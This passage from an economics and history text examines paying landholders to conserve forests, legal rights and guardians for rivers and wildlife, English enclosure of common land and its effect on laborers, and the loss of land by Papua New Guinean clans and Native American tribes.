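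Whether people should buy less chicken or switch to chicken from slower-growing breeds depends on what the birds feel. Scientists could estimate how many hours of pain broilers of different breeds endure, and test how much food a bird will give up to avoid that pain. If slower-growing birds spent most of their lives free of pain, Blackorby and Donaldson's argument would favor paying more for those birds over giving up chicken. If they suffered nearly as much as fast-growing birds, eating less chicken would be the better choice.

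## Payments for ecosystem services and property held for nature

A farmer who owns a forest can sell its timber and then sell maize grown on the cleared land. She usually can't charge for the carbon in its trees, the clean water that runs off it or the birds that nest there, so she may gain from cutting down a forest that is worth more to other people if it is left standing. One remedy is to pay her to keep the forest. Another is to give the forest or its animals rights and money of their own.

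### What the buyer gets

Under payments for ecosystem services, landholders volunteer to look after a forest, wetland or soil and are paid only if they do. The buyer may be a government, a charity, or a company that wants to offset its pollution. In the 1990s New York City began paying for land and cleaner farming in the Catskill Mountains, where much of its water comes from, because a filtration plant would have cost billions of dollars.

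Suppose a program pays 100 owners $100 a year each to keep one hectare of forest. If 80 of them had no plans to clear it, the $10,000 saves only 20 hectares. If timber dealers then cut 10 extra hectares elsewhere, the program saves a net 10 hectares, at $1,000 each instead of $100. If the payments stop after five years and the other 20 owners clear their forest, the program has only delayed the loss. Economists call these problems additionality, leakage and permanence.

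### Costa Rica's national program

Costa Rica began paying forest owners nationwide in 1997, mostly with money from a fuel tax. Its forest law recognizes four services: storing carbon, protecting water, protecting biodiversity and providing scenery. Forest now covers more than half the country, far more than in the 1980s.

The payments probably caused little of this recovery at first. The economists Juan Robalino and Alexander Pfaff estimated that the payments prevented clearing on at most 2 of every 1,000 enrolled hectares a year between 1997 and 2000. Deforestation was already low, and owners tended to enroll land they were unlikely to clear. Rodrigo Arriagada and colleagues found a larger effect in the Sarapiquí region, where over eight years participating farms gained forest equal to 11 to 17 percent of the area under contract.

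The same law that created the payments also banned most clearing of natural forest. Without the payments, owners might have resisted the ban. If so, comparing enrolled and unenrolled land understates the good the payments did, because the ban covered both.

### A lottery among Ugandan villages

Costa Rican owners chose whether to enroll, so researchers have to guess what they would have done without the money. Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for carbon*, avoided this problem by using public lotteries to choose which of 121 villages in western Uganda would get a program. From 2011 to 2013, a local conservation group offered forest owners in the 60 villages chosen $28 a year for each hectare of forest they left standing, and sent monitors to check. Owners had to enroll all their primary forest, so they could not hold back the part they meant to clear. The average owner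 had about two hectares, which would earn $56 a year, or 16 percent of the median household's income.

Only 32 percent of eligible owners enrolled. Most of the others had not heard of the program or did not understand it, and some feared it was a trick to take their land. Even so, between satellite images taken before the program and about a year and a half into it, tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in the villages with payments and by 9.1 percent in the villages without them.

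The program worked this well because the owners who enrolled were not mainly those who would have kept their trees anyway. If the same number had enrolled, but only from the owners least likely to cut, the program would have saved no trees. Jayachandran and colleagues also looked for leakage. They measured tree cover across whole villages, so their result allows for owners who spared one plot and cut another nearby. They found no sign of extra cutting in comparison villages close to the program, but because Uganda's market for timber and charcoal is national, they could not rule out more cutting farther away.

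The program cost 46 cents per ton of carbon dioxide it delayed, with 20 cents going to owners and 26 cents to running costs. Whether the delay was worth that much depends on what the owners did next. The table uses the US government's estimate at the time, which was $39 of damage per ton.

| What owners do when payments stop | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| Clear all the spared forest at once | $0.80 |
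| Clear 50 percent faster than other owners until they catch up | $2.40 |
| Go back to clearing at their normal rate | $14.80 |

*Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018) used satellite images from nearly four years later and found that former recipients had gone back to clearing. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation* followed 268 owners in western Uganda and also found that recipients had resumed clearing, but they had kept the forest they gained while the payments lasted. That fits the last row of the table best, so the program may have been a bargain even though its effect on behavior did not last. But the second study did not rely on a lottery, and recipients may have differed from other owners in ways it did not account for.

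The program probably hurt poorer neighbors who owned no forest. Owners who took part patrolled their land more and let fewer people gather firewood there, and these neighbors had often relied on that wood. They could not enroll for payments themselves, because payments for nature go to people who already hold land.

### Forest carbon credits

Companies that want to offset their emissions can buy carbon credits, each supposed to represent one ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the air. Many credits come from forest projects under REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation). A project earns credits for the difference between its forecast of forest loss, called the baseline, and the actual loss.

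Suppose a developer forecasts that a forest will lose 2,000 hectares without a conservation project, and with the project it loses 600. The developer can sell credits for 1,400 hectares. But if losses in similar forests nearby show that this one would have lost only 700 hectares without the project, the project saved only 100. The developer earns more when the forecast is higher, but an honest forecast can also be too high. Deforestation fell across the Brazilian Amazon during the early years of several projects there, so forecasts based on earlier rates of loss were too high.

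West and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work*, checked 26 forest carbon offset projects in six countries. To estimate what would have happened without each project, they combined unprotected areas into a comparison forest with a similar history of loss. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that 18 of the projects had published enough about their baselines for a closer look. For those, West and colleagues estimated that about 6 percent of the expected credits matched real reductions.

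Verra, the organization that certifies most of these credits, posted a rebuttal the day after the study appeared. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) objects that the study covered a small part of the 93 registered projects and left two of the 26 out of the analysis. Edward Mitchard and other scientists also argued that West's team had used unsuitable satellite data and poorly matched comparison forests.

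Verra was right that the sample was small, though it has a financial interest in the outcome. That objection is much weaker now that *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has examined 52 projects in 12 countries. The study also found that projects claimed too much, though some did reduce deforestation. It used the same general method as West, so it does less to answer doubts about the comparison forests.

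A charity that overestimates how much forest it saved has still saved some, but an overstated offset can leave the air worse off because the buyer uses it to justify its own pollution. In the example, if a company offsets its emissions with all the credits, real savings match only a fourteenth of those emissions. Two outside scientists quoted by Mongabay warned, however, that forests could lose funding if companies stop buying credits for fear of bad publicity.

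### The Tropical Forest Forever Facility

Brazil designed the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, a fund that avoids baselines. The World Resources Institute explains that it would pay countries for each hectare of standing forest rather than for emissions they claim to have prevented. The fund would reward countries that never cut their forests, which carbon credits do badly, but it would also pay for huge areas that nobody was about to clear.

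Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) describes the original plan. Governments and charities would put in $25 billion, private investors would add $100 billion, and the fund would invest it all in bonds. After paying its investors, it would give forest countries about $4 a hectare each year. A country would qualify only if its forest loss averaged no more than 0.5 percent a year over three years. It would have to pass a fifth of the money to Indigenous peoples and traditional communities.

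One critic told Carbon Brief that $4 a hectare was a "ridiculous" sum next to the profit from export crops. The incentive not to clear is stronger than that figure suggests, because the fund deducts money for every hectare lost. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *COP30* puts the deduction at $400 a hectare when the rate of loss is below 0.3 percent, and up to $800 when it is higher. A country with 10 million hectares would start with $40 million and lose $8 million of it if it cleared 20,000 hectares. But the government bears that loss, which affects a rancher only if the government pays him to stop clearing or enforces the law against him.

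The critics' worry that investors would be paid first is harder to answer. Paying $4 a hectare on a billion hectares takes $4 billion a year, so a $125 billion fund would have to earn about 3.2 percentage points more than it paid its investors. In a bad year for bonds, the forest payments would shrink first.

The fund now has a board and is hosted by the World Bank, but it doesn't have enough money, according to BusinessGreen's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) reports that by November 12 the fund had raised $7.8 billion of its year-end target of $10 billion in public and charitable money. Norway's loan of up to $3 billion depends on reaching that target. Three days later Canada offered up to $392 million over four years, according to The Rio Times' *Canada Offers Up to US$392M for Forest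 Fund* (2026), which would still leave a gap of about $1.8 billion. The organizers now propose a $50 billion first version, which would pay for about 400 million hectares at the same margin. Climate Home News reported in March that payments were unlikely to start before 2028.

Governments can also pay each other directly. Norway announced a NOK 600 million reward for Brazil, which had cut deforestation in the Amazon by 70 percent in four years (Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment, *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation*, 2026). Brazil had also stepped up enforcement of its forest laws, so we can't tell from the fall alone how much the prospect of Norwegian money contributed.

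### Whose wants the payments serve

All these buyers are people paying for what people want. New York can pay to protect the Catskills, but poor villagers below an equally fragile hillside cannot afford to pay the farmers above them to protect it.

A species that nobody uses or admires gets protection only when it lives in a place people will pay to protect. Suppose a rainforest stores enough carbon for a buyer to offer $2,000 a hectare, while a patch of dry scrub stores a tenth as much and is the only home of a certain snail. If the owners could earn $500 a hectare by clearing either one, the rainforest's owner would keep it, but the scrub's owner would clear it and the snail would die out. The payments can also do harm, because a buyer who wants only carbon may prefer a plantation of fast-growing trees to the native grassland it replaces.

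People pay to protect some animals simply because they are glad those animals exist. These payments help gorillas and pandas more than snails, and they depend on the tastes and wealth of the people who care, as was the case with hens.

### Whether payment weakens other motives

People who look after a forest because they think it is right may come to see it as a job if a buyer starts to pay them, and stop when the payments end. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar effect in Switzerland in 1993, when they asked residents of possible sites for a nuclear waste facility whether they would accept it. About half said yes, but only a quarter did when the researchers added an offer of compensation.

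The best evidence on forests is more reassuring. *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (Vorlaufer 2023) studied a Ugandan program long after it ended and found no such damage. The finding that former recipients kept their extra forest also suggests this, since people who had lost their other reasons to conserve would probably have cleared faster than their neighbors. But most Ugandan owners were already cutting trees before the program, so they may have had little motive to conserve without pay in the first place. The danger is greater where a community already protects a sacred grove without pay and an outsider offers money for it.

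A stronger test of payments would run the Ugandan lottery across whole districts, count trees there and in the surrounding region, and keep counting for ten years after the payments stopped. If the paid districts still had more forest and the surrounding region had not lost more than usual, the result would answer economists' three concerns: whether payments save forest that would otherwise be cleared, whether they push clearing elsewhere, and whether the gains last. The Brazilian fund will be harder to judge because countries choose whether to join. The fairest test would compare forests on either side of a border where only one government receives the money.

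### Christopher Stone's guardians

Payments for ecosystem services leave the decision with the landowner and the buyer. In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that natural objects such as rivers and forests should have legal rights of their own. In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, Stone (2010) recalls that he blurted out the idea to wake up a property class and then had to work out what it could mean.

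Stone began with a man who lives beside a river that a factory is polluting. The man can sue, but only for his own losses, and he keeps any damages. He can also drop the case if the factory pays him enough, whatever happens to the fish. Stone wrote that three things would have to change for the river to have its own rights. A guardian could sue in the river's name. The factory would be liable for turning a living river into a dead one, even if no person lost money. The damages would go into a fund that the guardian would spend on restoring the river.

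Stone hurried to publish because of a case before the US Supreme Court. The government had approved a $35 million Disney resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California, and a lower court had ruled that the Sierra Club could not challenge it because the club itself was not injured. The Supreme Court agreed. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, citing Stone, and would have let the valley sue in its own name. Disney never built the resort, and Congress added the valley to a national park in 1978.

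Stone's plan avoids the question of whether a river has interests, because the guardian only needs to know what condition the river was in before the damage. That works for pollution, but it gives less guidance when a river has been changing for centuries and people disagree about which earlier condition to restore.

### The Whanganui River

New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The law settled a dispute with the Māori tribes of the river, who regard it as an ancestor and had pressed their claims since the 1870s. The government transferred the parts of the riverbed it owned to the river. Two guardians, one chosen by the tribes and one by the government, speak for the river, and a fund of NZ$30 million pays for work on its health. Officials who make decisions affecting the river must recognize and provide for its new status.

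The guardians have worked mostly through planning and negotiation. They have helped draw up a strategy for the whole river with councils, tribes and local businesses, and have taken part in rebuilding the port at its mouth. They now represent the river in discussions where it used to have no representative.

But Parliament left existing private rights alone and did not give the river ownership of its water. A power company still diverts water from the headwaters to make electricity, under permits that run until 2039. So far the river has gained most where other people had to give up little, as happened with hens in Europe.

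### Animals with land and money

The philosopher John Hadley proposes giving wild animals property rights in their habitat. A landowner who wanted to clear that habitat would first have to negotiate with a guardian for the animals. Karen Bradshaw, an American law professor, suggests using trusts, which already let a trustee hold property for a child or a pet. The trust would hold land for all the wildlife on it together. This would avoid competing legal claims between species, but it would also let the trustee look after populations while ignoring the suffering of individual animals.

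Suppose a developer would gain $50,000 by draining a marsh, and people who like its frogs would pay $5,000 to keep it. If the developer owns the marsh, he will drain it and the frogs will lose their habitat. If a trust owns it, the trustee can refuse the $50,000, or accept the money and buy a larger marsh elsewhere.

Jonathan Ledgard, a writer and former foreign correspondent, wants to give animals money instead of land. Under his plan for "interspecies money," each animal or group would have a digital account. Cameras and software would identify the animals and check how they were doing, and the account would pay local people for work such as removing snares. His organization, Tehanu, began a pilot with mountain gorillas in Rwanda in 2024.

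Gorillas are a good choice for trying out the technology, since each one has a recognizable face. They are a poor test of the idea because Rwanda already guards them closely, charges foreign tourists $1,500 to spend an hour with them and shares some of that income with nearby villages. The account would do more for an animal with no paying visitors, but donors have to fund the account, and they are likely to think of gorillas first.

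### Whether a guardian is more than another human

Property held for nature faces the same objection as property held for future people: a living person has to manage it, and that person may be lazy, corrupt or loyal to whoever appointed her. In 2017 an Indian court declared the Ganges a legal person and named state officials as its guardians. The state government appealed, partly because it feared being held liable for damage the river caused, and the Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

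Defenders of guardianship reply that the same is true of a baby's trustee, and the baby is still better off with one. A shopper who buys cage-free eggs can change her mind at any time, but a trustee has a legal duty to put the beneficiary first, must spend the trust's money only on that beneficiary, and can be removed by a judge. Those constraints can change how a person treats a marsh even if her feelings about it stay the same.

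The reply is sound as long as somebody enforces the duty. A child whose trustee steals from her can sue when she grows up, but a marsh can never sue its guardian, so other people need the power to do it. Ecuador's constitution lets anyone enforce the rights of nature, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court used those rights to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. The decision cost a mining company and the government a significant amount of money, though voters could still amend the constitution.

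Researchers could compare water quality, fish and how often officials turn down profitable projects on rivers with guardians and on similar rivers without them. Separating guardians who have a budget from those who have only a title would help. For the Whanganui, the clearest test will come when the power company's permits expire in 2039. If the guardians win back a good share of the water, and electricity customers have to pay for the lost power, the river will have gained something its admirers had requested without success for more than a century.

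## Enclosure of common land and the growth of a propertyless workforce

The Ugandan villagers who lost firewood when a program paid forest owners had no legal claim to it, and many English villagers had an equally weak claim to common land. *Who had access to common land?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) estimates that perhaps half of England and Wales was common land in 1500. Commons now cover about 3 percent of England because landowners divided most of the common land into private farms, a process called enclosure.

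### Grazing, fuel and gleaning

Common land usually had an owner. The lord of the manor owned the rough pasture, known as the common or waste, and farmers owned scattered strips in large open fields. A common right let someone use this land for a particular purpose without owning or renting it. People with common rights could graze animals on the waste, on the stubble after the harvest and on the meadows after haymaking. In some places they could also cut turf or gorse for fuel, or dig clay and sand for building.

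A person could legally hold common rights either by having land in the open fields or by living in a cottage that carried a right. Village courts limited the number of animals to prevent overgrazing. A cottage right commonly covered two cows and six to ten sheep.

Other people used the land only by custom, because nobody stopped them. Poor families also gleaned, gathering the grain that harvesters had left in the fields. *Legal Change, Customary Right, and Social Conflict in Late Eighteenth-Century England*, by the historian Peter King, describes gleaning as of considerable importance to many laboring families. But in 1788 the Court of Common Pleas ruled in *Steel against Houghton et Uxor* that nobody had a common-law right to glean. Gleaning continued in many villages, but a farmer could now refuse to allow it.

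### From petition to award

Enclosing a whole parish originally required every landowner's agreement. An act of Parliament could overrule objectors, and from the 1750s such acts became the usual method. UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land* reports more than 5,200 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, covering 6.8 million acres, or about a fifth of England. The busiest period was the late eighteenth century. *The Village Labourer* (Hammond and Hammond, 1911) reports 2,000 acts covering about 3.2 million acres between 1761 and 1801.

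*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes how land was enclosed by act of Parliament. Landowners hired a lawyer to draft a bill and petitioned Parliament to pass it. From 1774 they first had to post a notice on the church door for three Sundays. A committee of members of Parliament, mostly from the same county and neighboring ones, checked the bill and heard objections. About a fifth of bills failed. If a bill passed, a surveyor mapped the parish and commissioners, usually three, heard people's claims. The commissioners then issued an award setting out who would get each plot. In the parish of Kingston Deverill, this took from June 1782 to August 1785.

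The petitioners also had to list every landowner, the value of their land and whether they agreed. Parliament had no official threshold before 1836, but it generally expected the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land, by value, to be in favor. If three landowners with land worth £8,000 in total wanted enclosure, the bill would have 80 percent support even if twenty smaller owners with £2,000 of land between them and forty landless laborers all opposed it. The *Inclosure Act 1836* required the consent of two-thirds by number as well as by value, but it still counted only people with a legal interest in the land.

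Objectors with property had a better chance of being heard. When landowners proposed to enclose Croydon, James Trecothick, a dissatisfied gentleman, got a special clause letting him buy part of the hills. Householders and smaller owners asked to choose one of the commissioners, but the House of Commons voted 51 to 4 against considering their request. The Hammonds concluded that the system left small owners and cottagers at the mercy of the powerful. Heldring and colleagues report that historians generally agree that there was little corruption and that commissioners followed the law carefully. Both can be right, because the law gave no standing to people who used the land only by custom.

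Owners of common rights received plots as compensation. If a laborer rented a cottage that carried a right, the plot went to his landlord. People who used the commons only by custom usually got nothing. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, quotes the historian J. D. Chambers, who observed that these users do not appear in the enclosure awards because they had no property rights.

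Sometimes someone else intervened on behalf of the poor. Stephen Demainbray, the rector of Broad Somerford in Wiltshire, told the House of Lords in 1830 that in 1806 he had refused a generous offer of land until the enclosure made some provision for the poor. The landowners were offering him the land in exchange for his tithes, his share of the parish's produce, so he had something to bargain with, unlike the poor.

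Small owners could lose even when the award was fair. Enclosure cost at least £12 an acre on average, including legal fees, new roads and fences. A farmer with 20 acres might therefore owe £240, almost five times his annual income, and might have to sell if he could not borrow the money.

### A laborer's cow

Humphries set out to show that common rights were valuable to working families. She valued them at the market prices of the rights and their products, or of similar goods. *'The Bull Is Half the Herd'* (Tan, 2002) reproduces her figures for cows. In Rutland in 1797, a cow's milk, calf and manure were worth £8.33 a year. The cow's winter hay cost about £3.50, and the right to graze it could have been rented out for about 25 pence in decimal money.

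The table adds this cow to the budget of a laborer who earns £18 a year, roughly the wage that Tan's comparisons imply. A cow gives milk only after she calves, so the last column allows for Tan's estimate that about two cows in three calved in any given year.

| | No cow | Cow that calves every year | Cow with average luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | £18.00 | £18.00 | £18.00 |
| Value of the cow's products | £0 | £8.33 | £5.58 |
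| Hay and grazing | £0 | −£3.75 | −£3.75 |
| Family's yearly income | £18.00 | £22.58 | £19.83 |

Losing the cow would cost this family a fifth of its income by Humphries's figures, or about 9 percent by Tan's. The family could recover some of this if the wife found paid work in the hours she had spent tending the cow. But Humphries points out that women and children did most of the work on the commons, so losing the commons made whole families depend more on wages and on whoever earned them.

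Some supporters of enclosure welcomed laborers' greater dependence on wages. J. Plymley, who reported on farming in Shropshire, complained that the commons gave laborers "a sort of independence" and led them to miss many days' work. A family that got milk and fuel from the commons could more easily turn down a badly paid job.

Tan also explains why many villagers who received land still gave up their cows. Before enclosure, village rules made a landowner provide a bull for everyone's cows, and one villager was fined in 1740 for failing to do so. Afterwards, each family had to hire a bull, which was expensive and gave the cow fewer chances to conceive. Tan calculates that a family needed about 6.4 acres to make up for one lost cow, but most people who received land for a common right got two or three acres at best, and often less than one.

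### How many laborers had grazing rights

Most laborers had no legal right to graze a cow on common land, and a cow cost about £10, more than half a laborer's yearly wage. In Weston Turville, Buckinghamshire, laborers made up 64 percent of the men in 1798, but Shaw-Taylor found that they owned only 2 to 3 percent of the 53 dwellings with common rights and made up 13 to 18 percent of the tenants. Farmers rented 69 percent of these dwellings, and some rented as many as five. From this and similar villages, Shaw-Taylor concludes that about 85 percent of farm laborers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century. An earlier article, *Parliamentary enclosure and the emergence of an English agricultural proletariat* (2001), reached a similar conclusion from ten settlements in the south and east Midlands.

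Other historians found much wider use of the commons. In *Commoners* (1993), J. M. Neeson described Northamptonshire villagers, some with little or no land, who relied on common land for grazing, fuel and food. Humphries cites work by June Sheppard on Yorkshire townships where every established household could use the waste.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Shaw-Taylor's evidence on legal grazing rights is strong for one part of England, and it suggests that laborers with a cow were the exception there. But lists of owners and tenants leave out people who used the common without a legal right, such as a woman who cut gorse for her fire or a family that grazed a cow illegally. These people may also have lost something at enclosure.

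### Marx, Polanyi and Chambers

Karl Marx argued that factories needed people who could live only by selling their labor, and that enclosure helped create them. He called the enclosure acts decrees by which "the landowners grant themselves the people's land as private property." Dispossessed villagers then had to look for work in the new industries. According to the Hammonds, villagers in Raunds, Northamptonshire, had predicted much the same in a 1797 petition against their own enclosure.

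In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that a market economy treats land and labor as goods for sale, although nobody produces either to be sold. He thought the speed of change mattered as much as its direction. Tudor governments could not stop enclosure, but in his view they slowed it enough for many people to find other work. He believed that England had a competitive labor market only after 1834, when Parliament cut back the poor relief that had topped up low wages.

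In 1953 Chambers disputed Marx's account, arguing that population growth supplied most of the new workers and that enclosed farms needed more labor to plant hedges, dig ditches and hoe turnips. England's population grew from about 6 million in 1750 to nearly 17 million in 1851, an increase far larger than the number of people enclosure could have driven off the land.

Population growth also created propertyless people, even without enclosure. Weston Turville had 53 dwellings with common rights, and a village did not gain more rights as it grew. If its population had doubled, most of the additional families would have had none.

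But Chambers's argument is mainly about the number of workers, and a village could employ more people after enclosure while those people became more dependent on their employers. Population growth probably explains most of the increase in people without property, but enclosure made it harder for some of them to get by without a wage.

### How output can rise while workers lose

In *A Marxian model of enclosures*, Cohen and Weitzman turned Marx's account into a formal economic model. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how enclosure can increase total output while making workers poorer.

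Suppose ten families can either farm a common or work for wages. If L families farm the common, each harvests 14 − L sacks of grain, because they get in each other's way. If M families take jobs, employers pay each of them 12 − M sacks, because each extra worker is less useful. Families switch until both choices provide the same amount, which happens when six families farm the common and four work for wages. Each family then gets 8 sacks.

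Suppose one person encloses the common and hires workers to farm it. Each added family reduces what the others harvest, so it raises the total by only about 14 − 2L sacks, where L is the number of families working there. The owner stops hiring when this increase equals the wage. Four families then work on the land and six work elsewhere, and each family earns 6 sacks.

| | Open common | Enclosed land |
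|---|---|---|
| Families working on the land | 6 | 4 |
| Families working elsewhere | 4 | 6 |
| Income of each family (sacks) | 8 | 6 |
| Landowner's income (sacks) | 0 | 16 |
| Other employers' profit (sacks) | 8 | 18 |
| Total output (sacks) | 88 | 94 |

The landowner and the other employers gain 26 sacks, and the families lose 20. Enclosure therefore passes the usual cost-benefit test, even if the winners never compensate the families.

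The families can still buy food because employers want their labor. The open common could support all ten families, with 4 sacks each, even if nobody wanted to hire them. On the enclosed land, the owner would have useful work for at most seven families, and without other jobs, competition for those places would push the wage toward zero.

The example exaggerates what happened in England. Villages limited how many animals people could graze, so most commons were less overcrowded than this one and enclosing them brought smaller gains. If Shaw-Taylor is right, most laborers also had less to lose. Where industry was growing, rising demand for workers could offset the fall in wages.

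### Yields and landownership after enclosure

McCloskey (1972), in *The enclosure of open fields*, describes enclosure as replacing many vague rights of use with clear ownership, free of village control. Supporters expected this to improve farming, because a farmer could try new crops without persuading the neighbors.

The economist Robert Allen doubted that enclosure did much to raise farm productivity. He compared 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had visited between 1768 and 1770, and found no significant difference in productivity between enclosed and open parishes. Rents were higher after enclosure, so Allen concluded that it mostly moved income to landlords. In later work he found wheat yields only 1.9 percent higher in enclosed parishes. However, the farms Young visited may not be representative. He met the farmers at the York races, but nobody knows exactly how he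 chose them.

Heldring and colleagues also point out that many parishes without an enclosure act had already enclosed much of their land privately, so they had some of the benefits. A simple comparison with these parishes would therefore make the acts look less effective than they were.

To get around this, Heldring and colleagues used differences between parliamentary committees. For each parish, they calculated the share of enclosure petitions from the 350 nearest parishes that had passed. A parish in an area where more petitions passed was more likely to enclose, for reasons that should have had little to do with its own soil or farmers. The pass rate did not vary with local wealth in 1525 or with how well the land suited wheat, which supports this assumption. They compared the pass rate with wheat yields and land values from surveys around 1836. They measured inequality with the Gini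 coefficient, which is 0 if everyone's land is worth the same and close to 1 if one person owns nearly all the land.

| | Simple comparison of parishes | Estimate using committee differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat yield in enclosed parishes | 4 percent higher | 45 percent higher |
| Gini coefficient for land | 0.07 higher | 0.22 higher |

The 45 percent figure is very uncertain, with a margin of error from about 8 to 80 percent. It also applies only to parishes whose enclosure depended on the committee, and these probably had the most to gain. Heldring and colleagues calculate that the average effect across all parishes is about three-quarters smaller, or roughly 10 percent. They also tracked rents on individual plots owned by charities, which rose by about 25 percent after enclosure, implying a productivity gain of around 7.5 percent. Allen was probably wrong that enclosure achieved almost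 nothing, but a gain of around 10 percent is a safer estimate for a typical parish than 45 percent.

The inequality figures count only people who owned or farmed at least one plot, so they leave out laborers who did neither. The figures show that land became more concentrated among owners and farmers, but not how much customary users lost.

Heldring and colleagues also used the 1851 census to test Marx's claim about factory workers. Enclosed parishes were more likely than others to send a large share of their migrants to the industrial north, but those migrants were no more likely to work in manufacturing. Many enclosed parishes were in the Midlands and the north, so their migrants did not have far to go. Enclosure seems to have pushed some people off the land, and those who lived near factory towns moved to them.

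### Land leases in Papua New Guinea

Custom still governs a great deal of land. In Papua New Guinea, clans hold about 97 percent of the country this way, and most people grow much of their own food. Companies cannot buy clan land, but a scheme that began in 1979 lets them lease it through the state. A clan leases its land to the state, which leases it back for up to 99 years to the clan or to a business the clan approves. During the lease, people lose any customary rights that the lease does not specifically protect.

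The scheme was meant to help clans start businesses, but many of the leases went to companies with foreign backers. Between 2003 and 2011, the government granted leases over about 5 million hectares, more than a tenth of the country. In 2013, a government commission of inquiry reported on 42 of the leases and found only four that had both proper consent from the landowners and a workable plan for farming. In many cases, a few people had signed on behalf of whole clans.

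Unlike most English laborers, these villagers had legal rights that a court could enforce. People around Collingwood Bay sued, and in 2014 a judge canceled leases covering about 38,000 hectares. But villagers who lose their gardens may be worse off than English laborers were, because only a small minority of adults in Papua New Guinea have formal jobs, and a family cannot count on finding paid work to replace the land.

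### Measuring what villagers lost

Historians could learn more about the effects of enclosure in England by tracking poor families before and after it. Satchell, Bogart and Shaw Taylor (2017), in *Parliamentary Enclosures in England, 1606-1902*, list the year and acreage of each award by parish. Researchers could match these dates with parish records of wages and poor relief, and compare parishes that enclosed with similar ones whose enclosure bills failed.

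If spending on poor relief jumped soon after enclosure awards, even in villages where few laborers had legal grazing rights, customary use of the commons must have been worth a lot. The jump should be largest where much of the enclosed land was waste, since people found fuel there. If relief and wages hardly changed, Shaw-Taylor would be right that most laborers had little to lose, and population growth would explain most of the propertyless workforce.

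## What happened to owners who could not defend their property

The English villagers who used a common only by custom had no title to show the enclosure commissioners. Many other people had treaties, deeds or registered businesses and still lost their property. Their cases test whether legal title protects an owner with little power or, on the bleak view, lasts only until someone stronger wants the property.

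### Treaties and court rulings

In 1773 and 1775, private investors bought land in what is now Illinois and Indiana directly from the Illinois and Piankeshaw peoples. The federal government later acquired some of the same land by treaty and sold part of it to William M'Intosh. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court upheld M'Intosh's title. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that European discovery had given ownership of the land to the discovering nation, and later to the United States. He also wrote that conquest gives a title "which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny." Under the ruling, the tribes kept a right to live on the land but could sell that right only to the government.

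The ruling left each tribe with one lawful buyer. If, for example, settlers were willing to pay $2 an acre and the government offered 10 cents, an owner who could sell to anyone would have refused the government's offer, but a tribe had to accept it or hold on to land that settlers were already moving onto.

The Cherokees had about as strong a legal position as any tribe. Treaties with the United States recognized their land, and by 1828 they had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper. But Georgians wanted the land for farming and, after prospectors found gold there, for mining. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which funded the removal of eastern tribes to land beyond the Mississippi. Two years later, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia gave the land to its citizens by lottery anyway, and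 President Andrew Jackson did not intervene.

In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million. Most Cherokees opposed it, but the Senate ratified it by one vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokees still in the East and forced them west. Historians often put the deaths at about 4,000.

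### From reservations to family plots

Tribes still held 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress passed the Dawes Act. The act divided reservations into plots for individuals, usually of 160, 80 or 40 acres, according to the National Library of Medicine's *1887*. The government sold the rest as "surplus." Suppose a 200,000-acre reservation had 300 heads of household, who got 160 acres each, and 600 children, who got 40 each. The families would keep 72,000 acres, and the government would put the other 128,000 up for sale.

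Perlego's *Dawes Act* reports that some supporters of the act hoped individual deeds would protect Native people from losing more land, while others wanted to speed up the losses. By 1934 only 48 million acres remained, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. *Dawes General Allotment Act* puts the figure at 52 million and reports that the government had divided 118 of 213 reservations.

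An 1867 treaty promised the Kiowas and Comanches that nobody could take reservation land without the consent of three-quarters of their adult men. Congress opened the reservation to settlers without valid consent, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court held that Congress could override the treaty.

Individual owners then lost many of their plots. The government at first held each plot in trust for 25 years, so the owner could not sell it. According to Project 1492, a 1906 law let the Secretary of the Interior end the trust early for anyone he judged competent. That person got full ownership but also had to pay property tax. A family with 160 acres, a $40 tax bill and almost no cash could lose the farm to the county within a few years. Others lost their plots to swindlers. *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)* reports that officials also forced some owners to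 lease their land to outsiders, usually for little money.

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) measures the land tribes have lost since the earliest records by comparing the counties where they once lived with the tribal areas that governments recognize today.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Area with at least one tribe present | Fell from 7.0 million to 0.43 million square kilometers, or 93.9 percent |
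| Area when shared land counts once for each tribe | Fell 98.9 percent |
| Tribes with no recognized land today | 42.1 percent |
| Average size of the remaining tribes' land | 2.6 percent of its former size |

These figures are approximate. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county if a tribe lived in any part of it, which inflates the historical areas, though gaps in the records reduce them. Today's area of about 105 million acres includes large parts of Oklahoma where most of the land belongs to other people. Neither problem is big enough to change the conclusion that tribes lost nearly all their land.

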